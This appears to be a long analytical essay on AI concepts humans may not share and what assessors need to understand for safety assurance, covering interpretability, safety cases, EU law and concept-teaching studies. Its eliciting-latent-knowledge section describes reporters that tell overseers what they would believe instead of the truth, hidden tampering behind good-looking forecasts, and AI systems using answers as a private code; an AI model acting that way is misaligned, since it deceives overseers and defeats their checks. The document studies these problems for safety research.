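*Cognitive closure* is the view that there are things a given kind of mind can never understand. The philosopher Colin McGinn, who made the idea well known in 1989, calls a mind closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts can never allow it to grasp that property. Jerry Fodor had argued along similar lines in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). Both reason from other animals. A monkey will never learn what an electron is, because its brain is not built for it. Human brains also evolved with a particular structure, so there are probably concepts that humans cannot form. McGinn thinks the concepts needed to explain consciousness are among them.

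People can ask a question and still be unable to understand the answer. Someone needs only a designation to ask "What is quantity 7?", but needs an interpretation to understand the answer. This is a problem for a natural objection to the comparison with animals, which is that a monkey cannot ask what an electron is, while humans can ask about almost anything and use language to build new concepts out of old ones. On this view, the comparison fails because human minds may be open in a way that no other animal's is.

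The idea that some concepts are closed to humans remains a general suspicion, because McGinn's argument does not provide a way to tell which ones are. His main example, consciousness, also has little in common with a quantity that a computer calculates from sensor readings.

In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel argues against Davidson by imagining people whose mental age never rises above nine. They could never understand relativity. If there were no other people, a philosopher among them might argue that it makes no sense to speak of things they could never conceive, and he would be wrong. Nagel thinks that ordinary adults could stand in the same relation to some higher mind. The example shows that something may exist even if we could never conceive of it. Nagel's argument requires only this, not proof that a higher mind exists.

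*Thomas Nagel's view that Davidson is an idealist* suggests how both philosophers could be right. A child may know every word in a sentence and still be unable to grasp the truth it expresses. Ordinary language might likewise be able to state truths that no adult could grasp. Davidson would then be right that no language is wholly untranslatable, and Nagel would be right that some truths are beyond human understanding. Nagel's point would be the one that matters for assurance, because an assessor cannot use a translation they cannot understand.

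Nagel's better-known essay on bats, which Pierucci and colleagues cite as a parallel to their own view, is less relevant to the problem. Nagel argued that someone could know every objective fact about a bat and still not know what it is like to be one. But an engineer can build and test a sonar without knowing what it is like to be a bat, and the regulator does not need to know what, if anything, it is like to be a grid controller.

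The most modest argument that an AI system could hold concepts no human can learn is that people have limited memory and time. I think this argument has the strongest evidence, though it is more about what people can learn in practice than what they could learn in principle.

A botanist who read one exception to the seed rule every second for eight hours a day would need almost four years to get through all forty million, and by then she would have forgotten most of them. Deutsch answers that she can use a computer, and he quotes Einstein's remark that "My pencil and I are more clever than I." One commenter on the forum post replies convincingly that the pencil helped because the important results ended up back in Einstein's head, where he could reason further with them. The botanist can sort seeds with her computer, but she never gets back a result short enough to reason with.

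### Whether different learners reach the same concepts

If unrelated learners all arrive at the same concepts, those concepts probably reflect the world more than the quirks of any one learner. People live in the same world, so they might be able to learn those concepts too.

In 2021 the alignment researcher John Wentworth set out one version of this idea, the *natural abstraction hypothesis*. It has three parts. First, most of the detail in a physical system makes no difference far away, so a short summary captures what matters there. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, but for most purposes an engineer needs only its temperature, pressure and a few other figures. Second, these summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday life. Third, many other kinds of minds and machines would learn them too.

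If this is right, the controller's quantity may be a summary of the grid's state that power engineers have never needed. That would be good news, because a person with the same data could in principle find it. But a summary can be much shorter than a full description of the grid and still be too long for a person, as five thousand numbers might be even if the full description took several million. What a learner needs to summarise also depends on what it can sense and what it is trying to do.

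Research on smell gives some support to both sides. Pierucci and colleagues describe a neural network that learned to arrange molecules by how they smell. The arrangement also predicted how the smell receptors, nerves and behaviour of distantly related animals respond, so the network seems to have found something real that many species share. Yet people find smells hard to put into words, and languages differ sharply in how easily their speakers can name smells.

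#### What the measurements of convergence found

In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, that neural networks trained on different data for different purposes are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality". Part of their evidence came from comparing networks trained on pictures with networks trained on text. The more capable the language model, the more its activations for captions seemed to resemble a vision model's activations for the matching pictures.

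One measure of similarity between a vision model and a language model compares neighbours in a set of 1,024 captioned pictures. Each picture's neighbours are the ten others whose activations in the vision model are most similar to its own, and each caption's neighbours are the ten others most similar in the language model. The score is the average share of a picture's neighbours whose captions are also neighbours of its caption. Two unrelated models would score about 1% by chance (10 in 1,023). Global measures instead compare the whole pattern of similarities among the pictures with the pattern among the captions.

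Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that large networks can get high similarity scores for reasons unrelated to convergence. Global measures give even random activations a positive score, which grows with the number of activations in a layer relative to the number of pictures. Deep networks have a further advantage because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. If each comparison has a 1% chance of looking impressive by luck and the comparisons are independent, two four-layer networks, with 16 comparisons, have a 15% chance of at least one lucky match. Two twelve-layer networks, with 144 comparisons, have a 76% chance. The real effect is smaller because neighbouring layers resemble each other, but deeper networks still have an advantage.

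To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched their pictures, and repeated the entire comparison, including the choice of the best layers. They did this many times and took as their threshold τ the score that only about 5% of the shuffled comparisons exceeded. For a measure with a maximum of 1, an original score *s* then becomes

calibrated score = max((*s* − τ)/(1 − τ), 0)

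With invented numbers, a score of 0.40 against a threshold of 0.30 becomes about 0.14, and a score of 0.28 becomes zero.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Before the correction, the standard global measure correlated at 0.86 with the language model's capability. Afterwards the correlation was 0.45, and the scores no longer rose systematically with model size. The correlation for the neighbour measure stayed near 0.85. The networks increasingly agreed on which items were neighbours, but not on how far apart the items were. The researchers call this the *Aristotelian representation hypothesis*. They present it as a refinement of the Platonic one, since networks that agreed on the whole arrangement would also agree on neighbours. They found the same pattern with video when the video model was large enough. They caution that there is no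 true scale of similarity to check the scores against.

Philosophers have questioned whether these scores support conclusions about reality. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align, but objects that they cannot converge to the underlying probabilities of events, because those probabilities are not a representation. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that agreement on local, task-relevant structure does not justify claims about a single underlying reality.

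Even complete convergence would only be convergence between machines. None of the learners in the 204 pairs was a person, and as Pierucci and colleagues point out, two networks could converge on a distinction that people cannot adequately describe. The altered photographs described earlier come close to an example, because two networks were sensitive to some of the same patterns that people could not see. The comparison with captions also favours familiar concepts, because people took the pictures and wrote the captions for other people.

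Pierucci and colleagues also report a more hopeful proposal, that features shared by many networks are especially likely to match activity in the human brain. Such a match would not show that people could understand those features. For example, your visual system judges distance partly from tiny differences between the images in your two eyes, and you can use it all your life without knowing what it calculates.

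### Why searches for human concepts cannot count the others

Researchers have found many familiar concepts in neural networks, including sentiment, location, truth and refusal, but this does not establish that networks contain little else. Networks could organise information in an enormous number of ways, which makes it puzzling that researchers keep finding concepts they already had. Pierucci and colleagues call this a "Fermi paradox", after the question of why nobody has met any aliens in such a large universe.

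Researchers find human concepts in networks largely because they look for them. A probe needs examples that somebody has labelled. Other methods start with a fixed vocabulary of objects and textures, or with a personality trait that a researcher has described in words. If researchers test a network for 500 concepts from a dictionary and find 450, they have found 90% of the concepts they tested for, but they do not know what percentage of the network's concepts they have found, because they do not know how many it has.

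Methods that need no labels are better, but they also rest on assumptions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi explain that a researcher who uses a sparse autoencoder assumes that features are directions and that few are active at once. With some versions, the researcher also assumes that a feature is rarely both weak and important. The autoencoder might split a concept that doesn't fit these assumptions across several features, or miss it entirely. Researchers then commonly judge the features by whether people can label them sensibly, so they could count an unshared concept that the autoencoder did find as a failure.

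Alternatively, engineers could rebuild the grid controller's decisions from the concepts they understand and measure how often the copy disagrees with the original. This would usefully show how much they had failed to explain. But the disagreements would come from a mix of unshared concepts, random noise, errors in the tool and ordinary concepts nobody had thought to try, and their frequency would not show how much they mattered in an ice storm.

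The bias does not show that unshared concepts are common. Language models learn mostly from text that people wrote, which is a good reason to expect that they share many concepts with people. That reason does not apply to the grid controller, which learned from sensor readings.

### When the concept takes too long to learn

Suppose the regulator must decide by October whether the controller may run the grid that winter. Her position in October is almost the same whether a good teacher could explain the quantity to her in three years or nobody ever could, because in both cases she cannot yet judge the company's case. Understanding the quantity by the time the licence expired would make no difference to the households on the grid.

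One commenter on Deutsch imagined adding hardware to his brain until he could understand anything. He wrote that his future self still could not explain its new understanding to his present self, just as he could not explain semiconductor physics to himself in kindergarten.

If the concept is learnable, the regulator can license the controller for one winter at a time while her staff study the concept, or consult somebody who has already learned it. Chess grandmasters, for example, have learned new ideas from a chess program. But she usually won't know that a concept is learnable until someone has learned it. And if the company retrains the controller every spring, the new version may use a different quantity, and her staff would have to start again.

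## What kind of understanding an assurance case needs

The regulator has to decide by October, and she will not know by then what the controller's quantity is. Whether this stops her depends on what a case requires her to understand. There are four candidates:

- the *claim*, for example that the controller will cause no more than one major blackout in twenty years
- the *argument* from the evidence to the claim
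- the *evidence*, such as the trial records
- the *mechanism*, meaning how the controller turns sensor readings into switching decisions

She has to understand the claim herself. If she did not know what a blackout was, she could not say whether one in twenty years was acceptable, and the public relies on her to make that judgement. She has to understand the argument too, though she can rely on experts for parts of it. If a statistician tells her that a calculation is correct, she can take his word for it as long as she knows what the calculation is for and what it assumes. As for the evidence, she needs to know what the engineers measured, in what conditions, and why it bears on the claim, but she need not be able to take the measurements herself.

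It is less clear that an assessor must understand the mechanism. The assessor of the brakes had to understand it because the argument relied on how the two circuits worked. If a company could write an argument in which no step relied on the mechanism, its assessor could ignore it. So the regulator should ask how much of the company's argument would remain if she crossed out every step that depends on the quantity.

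### Near-complete understanding

Engineers who build aircraft controls and nuclear shutdown systems would expect very little of an assurance case to be left if people did not understand the system. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes the central tenet of their tradition, which is that people must have near-complete understanding of how a system works, what its hazards are, how the design removes or reduces them, and how anyone can be sure the engineers got all this right.

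A *hazard* is a circumstance with an unacceptably high risk of leading to harm. Engineers look for hazards, change the design to address them, and then look again, because a sprinkler system added to put out fires can itself fail. From this they work out requirements for the system. They check that meeting the requirements would keep people safe, that the detailed design meets them, and that the finished system follows the design. They also check that anything extra in the system, such as the unused parts of a software library, does no harm. It is hard to see how they could make the last two checks on the grid controller, because nobody wrote a design for the quantity to compare it with, and nobody can say which parts of the network are extra.

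The tradition requires so much because testing alone cannot give enough confidence. An airliner should suffer a catastrophic failure no more than about once in a billion hours of flight. If engineers run a system for *n* hours without a failure and know nothing else about it, the chance that it will run for another *n* without one is only about a half. They would therefore have to test for about a billion hours, or roughly 115,000 years. But if they understand the system well enough to be 95% sure that it contains no dangerous faults, *n* hours without a failure make it likely that the next 10*n* will also be free of failures, according to a result that Bloomfield and Rushby cite.

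On these figures, after two good years the regulator can conclude only that the controller has an even chance of two more. If she understood it as well as engineers understand an aircraft's controls, about twenty more good years would be likely after the same two. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that this longer forecast may not be justified for systems based on machine learning.

They consider near-complete understanding of such systems infeasible, but they do not rule out using them. They advise trusting the AI as little as possible and surrounding it with simpler systems, or *guards*, that engineers understand. On a power grid, for example, a relay can disconnect any line that carries too much current, regardless of the controller's commands, and the regulator has every concept she needs to judge the relay.

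Guards have limits. Disconnecting an overloaded line protects that line but pushes its current onto others, which may then overload, and large blackouts have spread this way. A guard works best when the system has a safe state to fall back on, and a grid in an ice storm may not have one. Bloomfield and Rushby also point out that some guards need AI themselves. A guard that stops a self-driving car from hitting other cars, for example, has to recognise other cars. They therefore expect most real systems to rely partly on guards and partly on whatever assurance people can get about the AI.

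### Understanding that is true enough

The fourth principle in *Fundamental Principles of safety assessment* (2023), from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), requires operators to show that they understand and control the hazards of their sites. An operator that buys an analysis must know enough to be an "intelligent customer" for it. Operators also cannot rely on risk figures alone, because ONR tells inspectors that apparently meeting the numerical criteria does not establish that a situation is acceptably safe. In its consultation draft, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), ONR keeps the requirement to understand hazards and also expects everyone who uses a safety case, from directors to the people who run the plant, to be able to understand it.

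The principle concerns hazards and their control. An operator can understand how a reactor might overheat, and what would prevent it, without being able to track every neutron. In *Understanding*, Bloomfield (2026) extends the principle beyond nuclear power, saying that the people who make a decision should understand the relevant risks well enough to decide validly and accept responsibility.

To work out what "well enough" means, Bloomfield draws on the philosopher Catherine Elgin's *True Enough* (2017). Elgin thinks that a person understands a subject when she can use her account of it to reason, explain and act. The parts of the account must support each other, and it must fit the facts, but it need not be literally true throughout. The London Underground map, for instance, is wrong about most distances, which makes it easier for passengers to use. Elgin calls such helpful inaccuracies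 *felicitous falsehoods*. Bloomfield points out that assurance cases are full of them, because every model of a risk leaves something out.

This standard is easier to meet than near-complete understanding, but still hard. A simplification is true enough for some purposes and not for others, and somebody has to know which. The Underground map will mislead a visitor who decides to walk. The assumption that the two brake circuits fail independently was true enough for a drive to the shops but not for a long climb with a trailer. The assessor could tell the difference because she knew what the assumption left out.

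If the engineers at the power company tell the regulator that their quantity is roughly the strain on the grid, that description might be accurate enough for the whole winter, or only until the first ice storm. The label might also make her feel that she understands the controller. Bloomfield warns of the illusion of explanatory depth, a bias in which people believe they know how something works until they are asked to explain it step by step. He proposes that decision makers have a document, called an Understanding Basis, that justifies why their understanding is sufficient for the decision.

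### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act sets a more practical standard for the systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 13, companies must design these systems so that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state how accurate the system is and which foreseeable circumstances could make it dangerous. Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system while it runs must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand its relevant capacities and limitations, notice when it behaves oddly, interpret its output correctly, avoid trusting it too readily, and override or stop it.

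These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The grid controller would probably come under the earlier date, because the Act's list includes safety components in the supply of electricity.

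Neither article requires anyone to understand the mechanism. An operator in the control room knows what "open switch 12" means and can override it. But a brilliant decision and a disastrous one may look equally odd to her, so she has no good way of telling when to press the stop button. Listing the system's limitations is also harder. The company can list those it found in the trials, but it would have to know what affects the quantity to know that the list was nearly complete.

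### An insulin pump and a policy adviser

All these standards assume that people can say what they want from a system and what they fear from it. Two hypothetical systems show how important this assumption is.

System A is an insulin pump for people with type 1 diabetes. Every five minutes it reads a glucose sensor and several other measurements, and sets a dose. The dose depends heavily on an internal variable that nobody can interpret. But the system's goal is to keep blood glucose between 3.9 and 10 millimoles per litre, the range doctors usually aim for.

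System B recommends policies to a regional government. It might propose changing the bus routes, the school day and the tax on empty shops together. It forecasts how this package will affect rents, jobs and journey times, but these effects explain little of why it prefers the package. It prefers it mostly because of a predicted change, effect E, in how the region's people will live together over the next thirty years. Nobody has a concept for this change. Engineers can find the activations that represent E and read off its predicted size, so they have a designation for it but no interpretation.

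The people writing System A's safety case can list the possible harms without looking inside the pump. Too much insulin can put a patient in a coma within hours, and too little can make her blood dangerously acidic. But they can't list every cause of these harms, because some causes may work through the variable. The people writing System B's case can list familiar harms such as higher rents, but they don't know whether to include effect E, which might be a harm, a benefit, or a benefit only up to a certain size.

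The specification comes next. It states exactly what a test or proof is meant to establish. For System A, doctors could require glucose to be in range at least 70% of the time and below 3.0 less than 1% of the time. This may be incomplete, because a pump could meet it while swinging a patient's glucose from one end of the range to the other all day. But doctors could notice that and add a limit on swings, because they know what they want from a pump. For System B, an official could write "E must stay above 0.6". This is just as exact, and engineers could test whether the system's forecasts satisfy it, but nobody could say whether the requirement was sensible.

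The specification determines what counts as relevant evidence. If nurses in System A's trial take blood samples and a laboratory measures the glucose, the results bear on the claim whatever is going on inside the pump. If a survey finds that people are happier two years after System B's package takes effect, this is evidence about happiness, but it is unclear whether it supports effect E, counts against it, or does neither, because no one knows what a sample of effect E would look like. Similarly, on Elgin's account, a swatch of cloth shows a customer the colour of the roll only if she knows that the swatch is a sample of the roll's colour.

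System A's makers have a serious problem generalising from its tests. Suppose 600 adults wear the pump for six months with excellent results. Doctors know which patients tend to respond alike to insulin and can compare their weight, age, kidney function and so on, but two patients who match on all of these may produce very different values of the variable. A teenager with a fever might be just like the people in the trial as far as the variable is concerned, or unlike any of them. The assessor therefore doesn't know which other patients the results apply to. System B's results are also hard to generalise, and a worse problem is that nobody can say whether its package succeeded even in the region that tried it.

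Assessors can still raise many defeaters for System A. The sensor may slip, the tube may kink, or the clock may be wrong after a long flight, and the company can test for each of these. But nobody can reason from the variable to a new doubt the way the brake assessor reasoned from the exhaust to the boiling fluid. A guard would help, such as a simple circuit that stops the insulin whenever glucose falls too low. Stopping insulin is safe for an hour or two, but a person with type 1 diabetes cannot go without it for long.

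Officials can raise defeaters for System B as well, but they cannot tell whether a reply answers them. If they object that the package will raise rents, the company can reply that effect E more than makes up for it. To judge that reply, the officials would have to weigh higher rents against an effect they do not understand.

A defender of System B could reply that an effect nobody can describe matters only if it leads to effects that people can describe. If effect E is bad, it will eventually make people ill or poor, or take away their control over their own lives, and officials can ask about those things instead. This is a good reply, because it makes System B more like System A. But the illness or poverty might come thirty years later, when nobody could trace it to the package. The reply also assumes that people can describe everything they have reason to care about, yet a child who never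 learns to read loses a great deal that she could not describe.

### Asking the system

If a system's activations already contain facts that people lack, perhaps it could be trained to report them. The problem of doing this reliably is called *eliciting latent knowledge*. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) introduce it in *Eliciting latent knowledge* with the example of a vault that contains a diamond.

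An AI system operates the vault's machinery. Its predictor takes what the camera has shown so far and a possible plan, and forecasts what the camera will show next. People judge the forecasts, and the system carries out plans whose forecasts look good. Some plans are too complicated for anyone to follow. One of them might let a thief take the diamond and play a recording to the camera, and the forecast would still show the diamond on its stand.

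To forecast that picture correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering. So the developers add a second part, the reporter, which reads the predictor's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond there?" They train it on simple cases where people are sure of the answer, and hope it will also answer correctly in cases where people are unsure.

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. Suppose the predictor represents what is at every point in space, while people think only of a few places where a diamond might be, such as the vault, a thief's bag or another country. The *direct translator* searches the points for the diamond and reports which of these places it is in. The *human simulator* works out what a person who saw the forecast picture would believe. The table shows how each reporter answers "Is the diamond there?"

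| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | Empty stand | No | No |
| A thief takes it and plays a recording to the camera | Diamond | No | Yes |

People can label the first two cases correctly, so those can go into the training data, but both reporters answer them correctly. Training therefore gives no reason to expect the direct translator rather than the human simulator. If people mislabel even one case, the human simulator scores higher because it repeats their mistake.

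One remedy is to penalise complicated reporters, because the human simulator has to include a model of how people reason about the vault, whereas the direct translator needs only the definitions of a few human concepts in the predictor's terms. But Christiano and colleagues point out that those definitions may get longer as the predictor gets larger, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size. For a large enough predictor, the penalty would then favour the human simulator. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* includes a proposal to reward a reporter whose answers help a second AI system with a task. That might favour the direct translator, but the two systems could also come to use "yes" and "no" as a private code. Other researchers would rather look for unusual activity inside the predictor than rely on the reporter's answers.

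#### A limit on training by feedback

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned the worry about identical answers into a theorem. They distinguish a truthful answer, which is correct, from an honest one, which reports the system's own best guess. Let *Y* be what the question is about and *o* what the system observes. The answer *y* is honest if, for every other possible answer *y*′,

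P(*Y* = *y* | *o*) ≥ P(*Y* = *y*′ | *o*)

where the probabilities come from the system's own model of the world. A system with a poor model can be honest and wrong.

The theorem can be set out as follows.

1. Whoever judges the answers makes no mistakes during training, but would make some in at least one situation outside it.
2. In every training situation, "give the honest answer" and "give the answer that the judge will believe" therefore lead to the same best behaviour.
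3. The training method has no preference between systems that behave equally well in training.
4. So the method may produce a system that predicts the judge's beliefs instead of an honest one.

The conclusion is only that this may happen. But if the judge does make mistakes in training, and they follow a pattern the system can learn, every fully capable system will predict the judge. The theorem would not apply if step 3 were false, which developers could achieve with, for example, a method that also examines the system's internals. Friedl and colleagues hope somebody will develop such a method.

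They assume that the system and its developers divide the world into the same variables. An assessor can therefore face the problem of the vault even if she shares every one of the system's concepts. Unshared concepts raise a further question, which Friedl and colleagues leave open, of what would count as an honest answer when nothing in the system's model corresponds to what the assessor is asking about.

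#### Answers that come out true for the wrong reason

A later objection is that even a guaranteed translator might match human words to the wrong parts of the predictor. The teacher supplies some answers, and training looks for a matching that makes them true, but there may be many. Suppose that, in every training case, the diamond was on its stand exactly when the stand carried 40 grams. A reporter could match "the diamond is there" to the predictor's representation of the weight. It would pass every test, but would still answer "yes" after a thief replaced the diamond with a 40-gram piece of glass. This reporter is not simulating a human, and it translates faithfully according to the matching it learned.

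More answers would rule out some of the wrong dictionaries. If the predictor contained a billion on-off signals that behaved like coin tosses, about 950 of them (a billion divided by 2²⁰) would match 20 yes-or-no answers by luck. With 40 answers, the chance of any matching would be less than one in a thousand. But the weight on the stand matches for a reason other than luck, and would keep matching until the teacher thought of including a fake of the right weight. The regulator has the same difficulty with defeaters, since both have to think of the right exception.

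In the extreme case, a reporter could work out what the teacher would answer and then choose whatever dictionary made that answer true. In 1929 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of sentences in a standard formal language is true under some interpretation. His proof shows that making a teacher's answers true is a weak requirement, although it doesn't guarantee an interpretation that uses the parts of a particular network. The predictor also can't correct the reporter's misunderstandings, as a speaker of another human language could correct a translator's.

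Even the right dictionary might not settle every new case. If a surgical robot turned a dog into its mirror image, down to the molecules, every organ would work and a vet who examined the dog would call it healthy. But the dog would starve, because its body could not use ordinary food. A mirror-image diamond, though, would be as good as the original. The difference depends on what people want from dogs and diamonds, and the teacher's answers about ordinary dogs may not contain enough information to reveal it.

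A reporter that overcame all these problems would help a great deal with System A. A doctor could ask whether tonight's dose was likely to take a patient's glucose below 3.9, and could act on the answer without learning what the variable was. Likewise, the vault's owners could reject a plan that lost the diamond without knowing how it had disappeared. Officials could question System B about rents, jobs, illness and anything else they had a word for, but they would not know what to ask about effect E.

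## Teaching or translating the system's concepts

The officials could weigh effect E against higher rents if someone taught them the concept or translated it into words they already knew. Researchers have tried both with real AI systems. Their results help an assessor only if she can tell a good lesson or translation from a bad one, and feeling that she understands the concept is not enough to tell her.

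### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a chess program that learned entirely by playing against itself and plays better than any human. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched the program's activations for concepts that people lack, then tried to teach these to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

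The search made use of the way AlphaZero plans. Before it moves, it explores many possible continuations of the game and settles on one. Let *z*⁺ be the list of activations at some step of the chosen continuation, and *z*⁻ the list at the same step of a worse one. The researchers looked for a direction *v* such that

*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ at every step

where each side is a score like the one researchers computed for the refusal direction. The direction *v* scores the good plan at least as high as the bad one all the way along, so it may represent something the plan is meant to achieve. Some plans work by preventing something, and for those the researchers reversed the inequality. They also preferred directions with few non-zero entries, to keep out irrelevant information. Nobody had to label any positions, so in principle the method could find a concept that no person has.

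Many of the directions were no use for teaching, because they represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position. To remove these, Schut and colleagues applied two filters. The first tested whether an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn each concept. They chose a version that picked the finished program's move in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second, a novelty filter, kept a direction only if the researchers could reconstruct it more accurately from AlphaZero's activations on its own games than from its activations on human games. This removed 27.1% of the rest. Because the novelty filter compares games, it shows that a pattern is more typical of AlphaZero's play than of human play, but a grandmaster might still know the idea and rarely use it.

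Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts in three phases, with about four puzzles per concept in each phase. They first looked for the best moves unaided, then studied AlphaZero's continuations for the same puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles illustrating the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. The table shows how many puzzles they solved by AlphaZero's standard.

| Grandmaster | Before teaching | After teaching |
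|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the grandmasters went from solving 25% of the puzzles to solving 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error (a measure of how far chance might have shifted that average) of 0.12. But a grandmaster can only gain or lose whole puzzles, so eight improvements, three ties and two declines imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain is then less than three times its standard error, instead of seven times.

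A bigger weakness is that the study had no comparison group of grandmasters. Someone who has just seen a dozen puzzles with strange solutions may start looking for strange moves, whatever concept the puzzles were meant to teach. The researchers acknowledge this, though they think players this good are less susceptible because they look for unobvious moves anyway. They did include a comparison group for the machine pupils, and pupils trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved less than those trained on a concept's positions. They could have done the same with people by giving some of the grandmasters AlphaZero puzzles unrelated to the concept.

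In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square, e3. AlphaZero moved it to g5 first, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and only then brought it back to e3. The pawn's advance weakens Black's king, so White can later give up its queen for a knight and a bishop, a trade every beginner learns to avoid. The grandmaster solved none of four puzzles before studying this concept and two of four afterwards. The researchers admit that it is unclear exactly what this puzzle has in common with another they show for the same concept, so the grandmaster may have learned to use a concept that nobody can put into words.

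The regulator could copy this method. Her staff could study a hundred of the grid controller's decisions, predict its decisions on afternoons they had not seen, and compare their scores with those of colleagues who had studied a different hundred. If they did better, they would have learned something about the controller. But a regulator who refuses a licence has to give reasons, and a company could hardly answer the objection that its controller's decisions looked wrong to people trained in this way. The chess researchers could also drop any concept their pupils failed to learn, whereas the regulator has to keep the quantity in her inquiry even if it is hard to teach.

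*Position: Interpretability Is a Bidirectional Communication Problem* (Ayonrinde, 2025) argues that this kind of teaching belongs in interpretability, the study of how neural networks work. On this view, a good explanation must be faithful to the system, understandable to the person receiving it, and well communicated, but researchers have mostly worked on faithfulness. Ayonrinde proposes two approaches, pre-explanation learning and mechanistic Socratic explanation, which both use an AI's representations to teach people new and useful concepts. Paying more attention to understanding and communication is sensible, because the regulator cannot use an explanation she cannot follow, however faithful it is. A clear, well-taught explanation that is unfaithful is more dangerous, because the person learning from it is badly placed to notice the error.

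### A new word, and the case of "lack"

*Position: We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that humans and machines have different concepts and need shared *neologisms*, or new words, to refer to them. A useful neologism would be general enough to apply in many contexts and precise enough to be informative.

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested the idea on Gemma, a small language model from Google. A language model begins by converting each word, or piece of a word, into a list of numbers, its *embedding*. The researchers added one new word to Gemma's vocabulary and started it with the embedding of an existing word unrelated to the concept. They kept every other number in the model fixed. They then trained the new embedding *e* on questions that ended with a request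 for an answer of the new kind, each paired with a suitable reply. The simplest version of the training adjusts *e* to reduce the average of

−log *p*(reply | question, *e*)

which falls as the model assigns the suitable replies a higher probability. The version they preferred also makes the model's ordinary replies less likely by comparison. They used 2,100 examples for each concept.

One concept was "one sentence long". Gemma's replies to the test questions normally averaged 42.9 sentences, but they averaged about two when the request included the new word. The researchers then asked Gemma for synonyms of the word. Gemma's suggestions included "lack", which looked like a mistake, so they tested it by asking for "a lack answer" instead. Gemma's reply on how to make tiramisu was then little more than "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat.", and the average across the test questions fell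 to 15.8 sentences.

Putting a description in place of the word and measuring what happens is a *plug-in evaluation*. Its score is the share of the gap that the description closes:

score = (result with description − ordinary result) / (result in training examples − ordinary result)

The training examples averaged 1.2 sentences, so "lack" scores (15.8 − 42.9) / (1.2 − 42.9), or about 65%. The word also worked on a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, where it cut the median reply from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call a word like this a *machine-only synonym* because it has the same effect on the model as the new word, but people see no connection between the two. Hewitt writes in a blog post, *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, that asking Gemma for "a single-sentence answer" does not produce the same terse tone as "lack".

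The check was worth making, because a reader who judged the synonyms by eye would have rejected "lack". It also exposed bad translations. For a word that made Gemma use "like" far too often, the suggested synonyms included "solitary", "lone" and "isolated", and none of the listed synonyms scored above 5%. That word's embedding started as the embedding of "single", so the synonyms may just be left over from the starting point. Across seven concepts, the new words scored 92% on average and the model's first synonyms 25%. Longer descriptions, which a second model wrote by summarising Gemma's answers to twelve questions about each word, scored 83%.

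But a high score does not show that a description is right. One of the new words made Gemma give wrong answers. The long description of it scored 127%, which means it made Gemma's replies more wrong, on a ten-point scale, than the training examples. The description included an instruction to reply with a randomly chosen word or a random string of characters. Such replies score highly for wrongness, and because the evaluation measured only wrongness, it could not distinguish them from mistakes such as miscalculations.

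People already had most of the concepts in these experiments, because people had chosen the training examples. One exception was a new word for replies that a stronger model, Gemini, assigned a higher probability than a reference reply. People have little intuition for what makes a reply more probable in this sense. Gemma's replies met the standard 67% of the time with the new word, compared with 28% when the researchers put five examples in the prompt instead. So people can name a concept and use the name to get what they want without having an interpretation of the concept.

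The engineers at the power company could also start by collecting afternoons on which their quantity was high. They would then be stuck, because the grid controller has no vocabulary to add a word to and cannot answer questions about synonyms.

### Putting activations into English

Other researchers translate the activations directly. An older method, the *logit lens*, converts the activations at an intermediate layer into a probability for each word in the model's vocabulary. Neuronpedia (2026), a website for exploring the insides of language models, introduced a Jacobian lens in July 2026 and an improved version in October. A list of likely words can be hard to interpret, though, and it may take a whole sentence to express a concept.

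*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that produces whole paragraphs. A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The *verbaliser* takes a list of activations *h* from one layer and writes an English description. The *reconstructor* receives only the description and produces a list *ĥ* that should match *h*. The two train together, and the verbaliser gets a higher reward the closer *ĥ* is to *h*. The method is attractive when nobody knows what the activations mean, because training doesn't require anyone to supply their meaning.

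The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared distance from *h* to *ĥ*) / (average squared distance from *h* to *h̄*)

where *h̄* is the average of all the activations. If guessing the average every time gave an error of 10 and the NLA gave an error of 3, the FVE would be 0.7. A perfect reconstruction would score 1. The NLAs for three Claude models reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

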